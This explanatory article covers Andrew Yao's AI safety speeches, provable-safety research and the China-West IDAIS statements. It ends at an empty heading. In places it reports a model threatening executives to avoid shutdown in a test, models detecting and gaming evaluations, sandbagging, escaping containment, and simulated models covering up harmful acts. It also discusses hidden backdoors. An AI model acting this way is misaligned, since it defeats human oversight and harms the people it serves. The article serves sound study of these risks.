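# Andrew Yao's speeches on AI safety governance and scientific cooperation between China and the West

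## Who is Andrew Yao, and what dangers from AI does he describe?

Andrew Chi-Chih Yao (姚期智, or Yao Qizhi in mainland spelling) is a Chinese computer scientist who works on the mathematical theory of computation. In 2000 he won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Since 2023 he has been one of the senior Chinese scientists publicly warning that artificial intelligence could escape human control.

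Yao was born in Shanghai in 1946, grew up in Taiwan and moved to the United States in 1967. He earned a doctorate in physics at Harvard and then one in computer science at the University of Illinois. He taught at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and, from 1986, Princeton. In 2004 he returned to China to join Tsinghua University in Beijing, as Jin (2025) recounts in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. He gave up his American citizenship in 2015.

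The Turing citation names his work on communication complexity, cryptography and pseudorandom numbers. Communication complexity counts the bits that two people must exchange to compute something from data that each holds separately. In cryptography his best-known puzzle is the millionaires' problem: two rich people want to learn which of them is richer, and neither will tell the other a figure. Yao showed that they can. His work on pseudorandomness has the most bearing on what he later said about AI. A generator G stretches a short random seed s into a long string. It counts as good if no efficient program A can tell that string from a truly random string U of the same length, which means that

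|Pr[A(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[A(U) = 1]|

stays negligible for every such A. The word "every" does the work. The definition covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and a proof, usually resting on the assumption that some problem is hard to compute, rules them all out together. Someone who has spent decades with guarantees of that kind will notice quickly that AI has none.

Yao is dean of the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences at Tsinghua. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) identifies him as dean of the university's College of AI as well. He is also dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a research centre that carries his given name. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, lists him among the "key policy entrepreneurs" behind the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to AI safety institutes abroad.

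The sources for his statements on AI safety are of very unequal quality. These are the main ones:

- 31 October 2023, Ditchley Park near Oxford: a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists, with Yao among the signatories. Full text, in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. He signed two more such statements in 2024, in Beijing and Venice.
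- 20 May 2024, the journal *Science*: a paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, with Yao as third author. Full text, joint.
- 4 July 2024, the World AI Conference (WAIC), which Shanghai hosts every year with government backing: a keynote. Organiser's summary, in Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024* (2024). Press paraphrase of his remarks at the conference, in Sun (2024), *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder*, and in a report by Zhang Yi (2024), *立即行动，共商共享推进AI向善*, for the newspaper *Wenhui Daily*.
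- June 2025: a speech on the risks of large models. Press reports of 24 June, which reach English readers second-hand through Fu and through MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. Neither names the occasion.
- 26 to 28 July 2025, WAIC: a press interview, mostly in paraphrase, by Jin, and a short report with one direct quotation, GMT8 Press' *Yao Qizhi* (2025).
- 17 to 19 April 2026, the Royal Society, London: a joint statement. Full text in Chinese and English, in Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026).
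- 18 July 2026, WAIC: a public conversation with another Turing winner, and remarks on universities. Digest of mainland press reports, in yam News' *圖靈獎得主上海論AI未來* (2026).

Every full text on the list is a joint one, so the evidence for Yao's own views is a handful of quoted sentences and a lot of paraphrase. The fullest account of his 2024 keynote is a summary by the institute that organised the forum, which has ties to Yao because he chairs its academic committee.

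### Leaked data and the word *anquan*

Yao called the keynote "Research Directions in AI Safety Governance". According to a summary by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, he opened with the risks of advanced large models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "including information, physical, and biological intelligence risks, and existential threats". An existential threat is a danger of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control of its future. The summary gives no examples of the other risks. "Intelligence" could go with all three adjectives, in which case Yao was perhaps sorting AI by where it acts: on data, in machines such as cars and robots, or in living things. "Biological" may therefore not refer to engineered viruses, although by 2026 he had joined colleagues in warning about those.

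The example Yao developed was more modest. He told the forum that large models tend to remember private data and that research on protecting users is still at an early stage. A language model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. If that text includes someone's phone number, especially several times, storing the number in the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) makes the predictions slightly better, so training tends to store it. A stranger who later types the words that came before the number may get the number. The model has no separate record of the number that someone could find and delete, as a bank could with a row in a leaky database.

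At the same conference, Sun reports, Yao said that AI has made data security 100 times harder to manage. Sun mentions no measurement behind the figure, and Yao probably meant "a great deal". In Sun's paraphrase, AI amplifies the risks that the internet already carried, and the danger grows with computing power, because machines become more frightening when they can solve previously unsolvable problems. Definitions like the one above assume an opponent with limited computing power, so a stronger opponent can break things that used to be safe. Sun does not report Yao making that connection, but it is a natural one for a cryptographer. Zhang reports a broader point from Yao, that AI touches almost every industry and therefore produces risks of every type.

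Yao's speech on AI safety covers privacy as well as human extinction, partly because Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Food safety, data security and national security are all *anquan*. English-speaking researchers mostly treat AI safety (the system does harm by itself) and AI security (somebody attacks or steals it) as separate subjects with separate specialists. A Chinese speaker can use the same word for leaked records and for AI that escapes human control. Translators into English have to choose between the two, and their choices differ. For what are plainly the same remarks of July 2025, Jin writes "safety governance" and GMT8 Press writes "security governance".

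The breadth of the word *anquan* makes it harder to judge which AI risks China worries about. The Carnegie Endowment's study of Chinese views on AI safety (2024) mentions "translation troubles" in a section heading. China Media Project, which analyses Chinese media, cites a pledge that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other companies signed in December 2024. Its Chinese title uses only *anquan*, while the English version uses "AI safety and security". China Media Project advises caution about the belief that China cares about the same safety risks as Western labs. *Anquan* can also cover political control. Fu reports a warning from the Ministry of State Security that "poisoned data" could mislead public opinion. A Chinese company's endorsement of AI *anquan* is therefore not, on its own, evidence that anyone there is thinking about human extinction.

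The ambiguity matters less in Yao's case because he names existential risk separately. The dangers at the two ends of his list also share an underlying problem, not just a word. Developers cannot predict what a model will do, whether that is leaking a private record or acting against the people running it.

### Models that deceive

In June 2025 Yao gave a more alarming example: "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI, quotes this from a *South China Morning Post* report by Vanessa Cai. MIRI used the line in a memo on encouraging signs from China, so it had an interest in choosing quotes like this one. But Fu, drawing on a report on the Chinese site Science Net, also reports that Yao warned of "existential risks" (生存性风险).

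Yao illustrated the danger with a story. In Fu's version, an AI model tried to avoid being shut down by sending threatening internal emails to company executives. A reader in *PRC elites voice AI-skepticism* (2025), a forum thread about Fu's article, translated the Chinese passage as saying that the model got into a manager's internal emails and then threatened the manager. An anonymous translation is weak evidence, but this version makes better sense, and another reader in the thread matched it to a test by the American AI company Anthropic. The firm, the staff and the emails in that test were all invented, so no real manager was threatened. The story is evidence of what a model will do when researchers set up a situation that tempts it, rather than of an accident at a working company.

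Yao's sentence makes a modest claim and a bold one. The modest claim is that models can deceive, meaning that they can create a false impression that serves some aim, rather than just get a fact wrong. Later news has supported this claim. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that AI systems under test "can become aware that they are being tested" and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This is an expert's description from a lecture, given without supporting data, and adjusting to an examiner is similar to deception but doesn't prove it. In September 2026 China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, known as TC260, listed deception and autonomous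 disobedience among the risks of models. Its document also covers industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, underperformed on purpose in evaluations or broke out of containment, as MIRI notes.

The word "will" makes this a bold claim, since it implies that enough intelligence brings deception with it. A sceptic in the forum thread raised the usual objection that machines rebelling against the off switch are a stock plot of science fiction. On this view, a model trained on human writing will retell the plot when someone sets the scene, and the result reveals nothing about the model's own goals. The objection has some merit as an explanation of where the behaviour comes from, but it is less reassuring about the danger, because a threat that a model sends from a working email account does harm whether or not it began as an imitation of fiction.

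A harder problem is that when a model recognises a test, its bad behaviour may be role-play and its good behaviour may be put on for the examiner, so neither is reliable evidence. An OpenAI researcher concludes in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how models would act if humans could not constrain them, and that models will "increasingly seem aligned even when they are not" ("aligned" meaning that a system pursues what people intend). This is one insider's opinion, and it may be too pessimistic about better tests. If it is right, though, Yao's prediction will become harder to check just when it matters most. There is good evidence that models can deceive, and under some conditions do, but nobody has shown that every sufficiently intelligent model must do so.

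### How fast, and how far

At WAIC 2025, a month after the deception speech, Yao spoke about how soon AGI might arrive. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. GMT8 Press reports him saying that everyone feels the AGI era is coming faster than imagined, which describes a mood among his colleagues. Jin reports the remark as a forecast that the era is coming faster than anticipated, and neither version gives a year.

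He was similarly guarded about loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In both reports, he credits other experts with the idea that AI may become smarter than humans once AGI arrives, and that humans may then find it difficult to control. He clearly takes the worry seriously, since he gave it as a reason for safety work, but he doesn't estimate its probability in either report.

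Speaking for himself, Yao argued that AI differs from traditional algorithm design because its safety has no theoretical guarantee. Someone who designs a sorting algorithm can prove that it will sort any list. A large model is built by adjusting weights until it answers many examples well, but no theorem guarantees that it will answer the next question well. GMT8 Press quotes him as saying that "AI security governance is a long-term, systematic and theoretical work." According to Jin, he also predicted a better life for people worldwide, provided that safety governance is done well.

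The joint statement from London in April 2026 is much more specific and has a different emphasis, putting misuse first. The signatories wrote that, on current trends, people outside government with minimal resources will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They also wrote that the most advanced AI systems already outperformed experts with doctorates on tasks relevant to designing pathogens. In the text that Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research published, loss of control appears near the end, in a "broader set of risks ahead". Because the statement was joint, it doesn't show which of these risks Yao himself would have put first.

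Three months later, at WAIC 2026, Yao focused instead on risks to careers and institutions. According to yam News, he said that AI in five years will be very different from today's. AI had mostly helped scientists analyse data and calculate faster, but he expected it to form hypotheses, design experiments, analyse the results and draw conclusions, and so perhaps to become an "AI scientist" able to do research on its own. As a result, he said, scientists who cannot keep innovating will find it increasingly hard to prove their worth, and even MIT and Tsinghua may lose their lead if they adapt slowly. He expected the structure of higher education to change in three to five years. The yam News article mixes Yao's remarks with those of unnamed analysts, so only the sentences it attributes to him by name can be treated as his.

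That account contains no warning about control, largely because one forum was about AI in science and the other about universities. Still, an AI that can do research can presumably do research on AI, which would speed up the development that Yao had already called faster than expected. Yao does not make this connection in the yam News report, but TC260 made it two months later. In its document, TC260 described a "self-accelerating trend" of models improving themselves and asked whether the pace may exceed human anticipation and control.

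Between 2024 and 2026, Yao's examples moved from what a model has stored, to what it might do to someone who tries to switch it off, to what it can discover without help. This shift partly reflects changes in the technology and partly the programme of each event. Data security, for instance, was a theme of the whole 2024 forum, and a second keynote speaker also spoke about it. Bengio and colleagues, including Yao, had already warned of an "irreversible loss of human control" in May 2024, six weeks before Yao spoke about private data in Shanghai. He also repeatedly raised the lack of theory. According to the organiser's summary, he called for foundational theoretical research in 2024, and a year later he told reporters that AI safety had no guarantee.

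## Why does he want AI that can be proved safe?

Yao briefly told reporters in July 2025 that AI, unlike traditional algorithm design, has no theoretical guarantee of safety. Neither Jin nor GMT8 Press reports him explaining what such a guarantee would look like, but his early work in cryptography is probably the best guide.

### Two millionaires

Yao published the millionaires' problem in 1982. In a profile for yam News, Chen (2026) credits it with founding secure multi-party computation, the branch of cryptography in which several people compute a joint result while each keeps their own data private.

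Suppose Alice has 5 million and Bob has 8 million, and both know that each fortune is a whole number of millions from 1 to 10. Alice also has a public-key cipher, so anyone can encrypt a number for her but only she can decrypt it. Yao's method, slightly simplified, goes like this:

1. Bob picks a huge random number x and encrypts it with Alice's public key. Call the result k. He sends Alice m = k − 8.
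2. Alice decrypts m + 1, m + 2 and so on up to m + 10. The eighth result is x, because m + 8 = k. The other nine are gibberish, but to Alice all ten look alike.
3. Alice picks a large prime p and keeps only the remainder of each result after division by p. She leaves the first five remainders alone, because she has 5 million, and adds 1 to each of the rest. She sends Bob p and the ten numbers.
4. Bob looks at the eighth number. If it equals the remainder of x, Alice has at least 8 million. Here it is one too large, so Bob is richer, and he tells her so.

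Alice learns nothing more, because k is random and m therefore looks equally random whatever Bob owns. Bob's side needs an assumption. To see which of the other nine numbers Alice changed, he would have to know what they were before, and for that he would have to decrypt without her key. (The remainders block a shortcut. If Alice sent the full numbers, Bob could encrypt each one himself and see which matched.)

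So if nobody can break the cipher in a feasible amount of time, and both people follow the steps, neither learns more than who is richer. This guarantee specifies what is safe, from whom and under what conditions, so a sceptic knows to attack the cipher.

### Why testing is not enough

Nobody can make a statement of that kind about a large language model. Developers instead try to provoke the model into bad behaviour, fix what they find and then release it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that ChatGPT was evaluated in detail for months before its release, and that users got round its safety measures within a day. Testers also have to assume that the model will later meet inputs like those they tried, and this assumption fails if the model can recognise a test.

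Cryptography makes matters worse. Dalrymple and colleagues note that someone can plant a backdoor in a model (a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour) that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. The same kind of hard-to-solve problem that keeps the millionaires' wealth private would then hide the backdoor from testers.

Yao seems to have had a similar worry in 2024. Sun reports that he quoted Alan Turing as saying that "we cannot predict what machines will do once they have enough computing power". The wording may be inexact, since it comes from a news report of a speech.

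A small example, not one of Yao's, shows what a proof adds. A program takes two whole numbers, each stored in 32 bits, and returns the number halfway between them. There are 2^64 possible pairs, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A machine that tested a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to test them all.

The obvious program computes (a + b)/2, which gives the wrong answer when a + b is too large to store. An unsigned 32-bit number can be at most 4,294,967,295. If a and b are both 3 billion, their sum exceeds that limit, so the computer drops the excess and the program returns about 853 million instead of 3 billion. Someone who tested the program only on small numbers would never notice the error.

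A better program calls the smaller number a and the larger b, then computes a + (b − a)/2, rounding the half down. The rounded half is at least 0 and at most b − a, so the answer is at least a and at most b, and it always fits. This short argument proves the result for all 1.8 × 10^19 pairs.

They prove nothing else, though. A useless program that always returned *a* would also have a correct proof, because the specified property only requires the result to be between the two numbers, not halfway between them. Most serious objections to provably safe AI are larger versions of this problem.

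### The programme in the 2024 keynote

In December 2021, before chatbots became popular, Yao named powerful algorithms, computing power and privacy protection as the new research direction for AI theory, according to *Experts advocate international AI cooperation, governance* (Song and Luan, 2021). His July 2024 keynote was broader. According to a summary by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, he called for a core set of technologies to keep data secure in large models, urgent work on alignment, and methods to evaluate it. He also used "Beneficial AGI" and "Provably Safe AGI" as examples to introduce what the organiser calls a "grand theoretical framework". He argued that AI safety governance had become an interdisciplinary field of its own.

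The summary doesn't name the privacy technologies. Yao cares most about secure multi-party computation, which could let several hospitals train a model together without showing each other their patients' records. The finished model could still recite a record it had memorised, because the millionaires' method hides everything except the answer, which in this case is the model itself.

Differential privacy is a better fit for that problem. It dates from 2006, and there is no record of Yao recommending it in the keynote. Take a training method M and two data sets, D and D′, that differ in one record. The method is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

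Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, adding one record can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely, so an outsider learns very little about whether the record was included. This guarantee against memorisation covers only single records. If someone's phone number appears in 20 records, the bound for adding all 20 is e^2, which means an outcome can become more than seven times as likely. The random noise that provides the protection also tends to make the model perform worse.

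Yao asked for work on alignment and its evaluation as well as for AI that can be proved safe. Evaluation mostly means testing, so he was asking for testing to continue alongside the search for proofs.

### Whose ideas were these?

The organiser's summary doesn't identify whose work Yao meant, so any attribution is an inference. "Provably Safe AGI" is the exact title of a talk that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave at MIT in 2023. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) cite it in *Provably safe systems* as a source of their approach. "Beneficial AGI" most likely refers to the work of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has long argued for "provably beneficial" AI. This match is less certain because other people used the phrase too. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, named a 2019 conference "Beneficial AGI".

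Yao knew Russell. According to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, the two launched the dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists with Yoshua Bengio and Zhang Ya-Qin in October 2023. Russell and Bengio co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Tegmark, Omohundro and others two months before the keynote.

#### Beneficial AGI: a machine that isn't sure what people want

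Russell's proposal starts with a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but that doesn't know what those preferences are. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the formal version as a game between a human and an AI. Both get the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The AI can do well only by watching the human, asking questions and accepting correction.

An off switch shows why. Say the machine is considering an action that it thinks has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance of costing 30. On average the action is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Switching itself off is worth 0, so acting looks better. But the machine can also wait and let the human decide. A human who knows what they want will allow the good action and press the switch on the bad one, and the average rises to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. In general, if U is the unknown value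 of the action,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

So the machine is never worse off for letting humans control its off switch. By contrast, the model in Yao's later story made threats to avoid being shut down.

The result depends on its conditions. A machine that is certain about U gains nothing by waiting, and if the human often presses the switch by mistake, waiting can do harm. Learning preferences from behaviour is also hard. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most kinds of data, even in unlimited quantity, cannot uniquely determine a person's preferences. Somebody who refuses cake, for example, may dislike it or may be on a diet. The theorem is also about an ideal player, and it doesn't establish that a language model trained on internet text is one.

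Yao's interest in this approach would make sense, since his Tsinghua page lists mechanism design among his fields. Mechanism design is the study of how to set the rules of a game so that players acting in their own interests produce the result the designer wants.

#### Provably Safe AGI: no proof, no permission to run

Tegmark and Omohundro put their trust in the checking instead of in the machine's motives. Their path has three steps:

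1. Use AI to discover useful algorithms and knowledge.
2. Have AI rewrite these as ordinary software that carries a formal proof that it meets a written specification.
3. Build hardware that checks the proof and refuses to run anything without one.

People can trust a valid proof even if a brilliant, hostile AI wrote it, because nobody can prove a false theorem in a sound system of logic. Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, says that a proof checker can be written in 300 lines of Python, which a person can read in an afternoon.

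If a terrorist tried to make a virus, the scheme would require a proof of safety at every stage. Unless a molecule was proved harmless, the design program would not produce it and the DNA synthesiser would not print it. This requires proofs about biology as well as code, and those are much harder to produce than proofs about a computer program alone.

### Three parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include researchers from both camps, combine the pieces in one scheme called guaranteed safe AI. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world outside it. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification, or at least puts a firm upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

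Their example is a self-driving car. The specification is a ranked list of rules about driving lawfully and avoiding collisions. The world model covers the other parts of the car, pedestrians, road layout and weather. While the car is driving, a monitor checks whether the assumptions in the world model still hold. If they don't, a simpler backup system with fewer rules to satisfy takes over.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad-hoc testing at level 1 and a proof short enough for people to read at level 10. Only levels 8 and above count as strong guarantees. They draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. That supports Yao's call for theory, though perhaps not for proof, since engineers reduced collapses with good models of loads and materials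 and generous safety margins.

### What could go wrong with the proof

Human values are very hard to write down. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on very many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler stand-in, such as a score from human raters, may track harm well until a powerful system starts to optimise for it, after which the score stops being an accurate measure of harm.

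Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal goal, and that many useful specifications are narrow. Nobody has to define human flourishing to require that a computer admit no one without valid credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser never make certain pathogens. This is a good answer for some of the dangers Yao lists, but it doesn't help much with deception, which he described most vividly and which is among the hardest to specify. A rule that a model must never say what it believes to be false requires some way of reading its beliefs, which Dalrymple and colleagues concede is difficult with a black box.

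A proof can also fail because the world differs from the model. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, who doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible. A proof based on today's physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories, and a design that anyone could prove safe might need an impossible amount of computing power. Hardware is probably a bigger worry than new physics. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware. The proofs covered the software and relied on the assumption that memory chips keep what programs store in them.

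The main reply is to include the uncertainty in the calculation. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system with a proof for n steps should stay safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over 10,000 steps, this lower bound is about 99% if ε is one in a million, but about 37% if ε is one in ten thousand. Omohundro said in an online discussion that the accuracy needed for safety depends on the strength of the adversary. Against a superhuman adversary, it would presumably be very high.

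Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to threaten humanity, then the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument is less convincing, because a defender needs a model that covers every plan an attacker might try, while the attacker only needs to predict the world well enough for one plan to work.

A third difficulty is the neural network itself. *On Controllability of AI* includes the view that proving anything non-trivial about an extremely complex system is most likely impossible. That goes too far as a general law. No single method can settle every question about every program, but people can write particular programs in a way that makes a proof possible, as with the halfway example. Large networks are not built that way, and Tegmark and Omohundro agree that the insides of language models look far too messy to verify easily.

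They therefore want to use neural networks to discover things, then replace the networks with ordinary verified code. Tegmark conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can be extracted this way. If he is right, the problem gets easier as AI gets stronger. But much of what a chatbot does, such as noticing that a customer is upset, may not be reducible to a short program. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for keeping the network as it is and verifying each output before anyone acts on it, though this still requires a specification and a world model.

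### How far verification has come

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that the two really hard steps were generating code that meets a specification and proving that it does. AI has since made both much easier. In November 2025 Tegmark reported that AI's success rate at proving existing code correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI was given only the specification and had to write both the code and the proof, its success rates in three programming languages were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

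These figures are a year old, and Tegmark expected them to improve soon. His group was also verifying Signal, which he said would be the first formally verified messaging app. Such work was rare before AI could help. Tegmark and Omohundro write that people needed "gargantuan effort" to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. The labor involved is now a much weaker objection to formal verification, at least for ordinary software.

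Each proof is still narrow. One might show, for example, that no input can make a program crash with a memory error. That helps keep hackers out, including those who want to steal an AI model.

The proof covers the code that runs a neural network, not how the model behaves. That code mostly multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, and a programmer can write down exactly what correct multiplication is. But what the model says depends on its weights, which are among those numbers. An honest model and a deceitful one can run on the same code with different weights, so a proof that the code never misuses memory holds for both. Yao's complaint of July 2025 is still correct for the behaviour of large models.

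In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) calls for AI systems that are "safe by construction". He compares making today's AI safe after it is built to making safe whatever comes out of an alien spaceship. Yao signed a joint statement in Shanghai in July 2025 that takes a milder position, calling for AI that is safe by design.

At least some research from Yao's own institutions tests AI models instead of trying to prove them safe. Concordia AI, which follows AI safety work in China, describes one such paper in *AI Safety in China #19*. *Nuclear Deployed*, published in March 2025, had contributors from the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and a leading author, Xu Wei, is vice dean of Yao's institute at Tsinghua. Concordia AI mentions Yao as the head of both institutions, not as an author. The researchers ran 14,400 simulations of high-stakes situations, such as wars and pandemics, on 12 leading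 language models. Many of the models chose harmful actions without any malicious instruction and then tried to cover them up, and the models that reasoned better were often more dangerous.

The paper fits the part of the keynote about alignment and evaluation, and it lends some support to the warning about deception that Yao made three months later. But it contains no proof of safety, and its results cannot establish limits on what the same models would do in situations nobody simulated. One paper also cannot show how the institute divides its effort between testing and theory.

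## How does he think Chinese and Western scientists should work together?

Yao has said little in public about how Chinese and Western scientists should cooperate, but he has done a lot to bring them together. In October 2023 he helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which scientists from China and the West draw up joint statements. He has signed all five statements. Only the first came with a published remark from him, in which the Center for Human-Compatible AI quoted him on the need to "work together as a global community to ensure the safe progress of AI."

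The reasons for cooperating are in the statements Yao signed with many others, not in that remark. In Beijing in March 2024, the signatories recalled that scientists and governments had coordinated during the Cold War and helped avert nuclear catastrophe. In Venice six months later, they argued that the risks are global because misuse of AI, or a loss of human control over it, could be catastrophic for all of humanity. If that is right, no country gains when someone loses control of an AI system, not even the country that built it.

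The Cold War comparison is popular with the dialogues' supporters. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likens them to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs met to discuss nuclear weapons. (Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the Venice meeting.) Recent events offer some evidence that scientists can talk when governments don't. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the two governments last held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024 and did not agree to start a new one until May 2026. IDAIS met three times in between. MIRI notes, however, that Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 to keep nuclear weapons out of AI's control, so the governments were not completely silent. The dialogues are also not entirely separate from government, since Fu Ying, a former Chinese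 vice foreign minister, signed three of the statements.

### From Oxford to London

Yao founded the dialogues with Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks; Stuart Russell of Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. According to Tsinghua AIR, the research institute that Zhang founded, the four brought more than 20 scientists and governance experts to Ditchley Park, near Oxford, from 18 to 20 October 2023. The statement came out on 31 October, the day before Britain's AI Safety Summit opened. Four of its 19 signatories worked in China.

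The signatories at Oxford mainly asked for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. They wanted a global network of research institutions, with advances in safety "shared widely". They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion.

#### Beijing: red lines

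The second meeting took place on 10 and 11 March 2024. Yao took part and signed, although the quotation in the organisers' report, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), is from Bengio. The signatories proposed that no AI system should:

- have the power to copy or upgrade itself unless people expressly agree and assist;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
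- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

The rule on deception protects the other four, because regulators learn what a model can do largely by testing it, and a model that could fool them might have broken all the others without their knowing. The rule on power is the vaguest because somebody has to decide how much influence is "undue", which is the same difficulty that specifications have.

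Under the proposal, developers would have to show convincingly that their systems won't cross the lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists three ways to do this: rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs. This allows for the provably safe AI that Yao spoke about in Shanghai four months later, but doesn't require it. The statement also calls for visiting-researcher programmes and in-depth AI safety conferences and workshops, which is the plainest answer in any of the statements to how scientists should cooperate in practice.

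On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organisers report that officials "expressed enthusiasm", but don't say which officials or what they promised.

#### Venice: a global public good

In September 2024 the group met in Venice and called AI safety a "global public good". In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that it is hard to stop anyone from using. A published method for keeping AI under control would qualify, because every laboratory could use it, and people everywhere would be safer if the laboratories did.

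Public goods are hard to fund. Suppose a research programme costs 10 and would be worth 7 to each of two countries. Neither will pay for it alone, because doing so would mean a loss of 3. If they split the cost, each gains 2, but each would gain more if the other paid for everything. The Venice signatories therefore proposed a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, with money from states, philanthropists and companies. They also asked governments to treat safety as a "cooperative area of academic and technical activity", separate from competition over AI capabilities.

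The English text from Oxford already used the phrase "global public good", but the Chinese version said "the common interest of the whole world" (全球的共同利益). The Chinese term economists use for a global public good (全球公共产品) first appeared in the Venice translation, which Tsinghua AIR published beside the English.

Yao signed the Venice statement, as did He Tianxing, a researcher at Yao's Shanghai institute. In line with Yao's own concern with guarantees, the signatories wrote that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model and cannot guarantee that an advanced system is safe. They wanted research into ways for states to check developers' safety claims, and perhaps eventually one another's.

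#### Shanghai: was it the first call?

Yao's institution played its largest role in the fourth meeting, held on 22 to 25 July 2025. His Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted it with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that now organises the series. IDAIS lists him second among 32 signatories, after Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies today's neural networks. Concordia AI (2025) also lists Yao as a signatory in its *Special Edition* on WAIC 2025.

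The group asked for safety assurance from developers, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research on AI that is safe by design. Jin describes the statement more boldly, as the first global call for governments and researchers to keep AI under human control and aligned with human values, and the Chinese news site Huanqiu also says that it made this appeal "for the first time" (首次呼吁).

This is wrong, because in October 2023 the Oxford signatories, including Yao, had already written that advanced AI "must be demonstrably aligned" with its designer's intent and with appropriate norms and values, and that "sufficient human control needs to be ensured". They also addressed governments and researchers. The reporters may have meant that Shanghai was the first of the dialogues to make alignment and control its main theme, which is closer to the truth.

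The evidence had changed since the earlier statements. According to Concordia AI, much of the Shanghai text echoes them, but they had mostly placed the danger in the future. In Shanghai the signatories wrote that some existing systems already show the "capability and propensity" to work against their creators' efforts to control them. Yao had voiced this worry shortly before, in June, when he warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people.

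#### London: attackers outside government

Yao and the other three founders signed the fifth statement, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). That account comes from Yao's own institute. Neither it nor the account from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research includes a remark by him. He also signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, a separate joint text on AI and biology.

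The London group asked states to recognise AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat and to commit to preventing them. The Chinese version goes slightly further, asking states to commit to preventing them *together* (共同努力防范). The proposed measures included tests before release, identity checks for users of the most dangerous models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The signatories said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination.

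The choice of threat was politically shrewd. Neither government wants a gang or a lone extremist to be able to shut down a power grid, and Xiao, too, considers misuse by such people the most promising subject for early talks between Washington and Beijing. The choice also avoided the hardest subject, because the London signatories asked for no limits on cyberattacks by states, which each government suspects the other of carrying out.

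### Why Shanghai?

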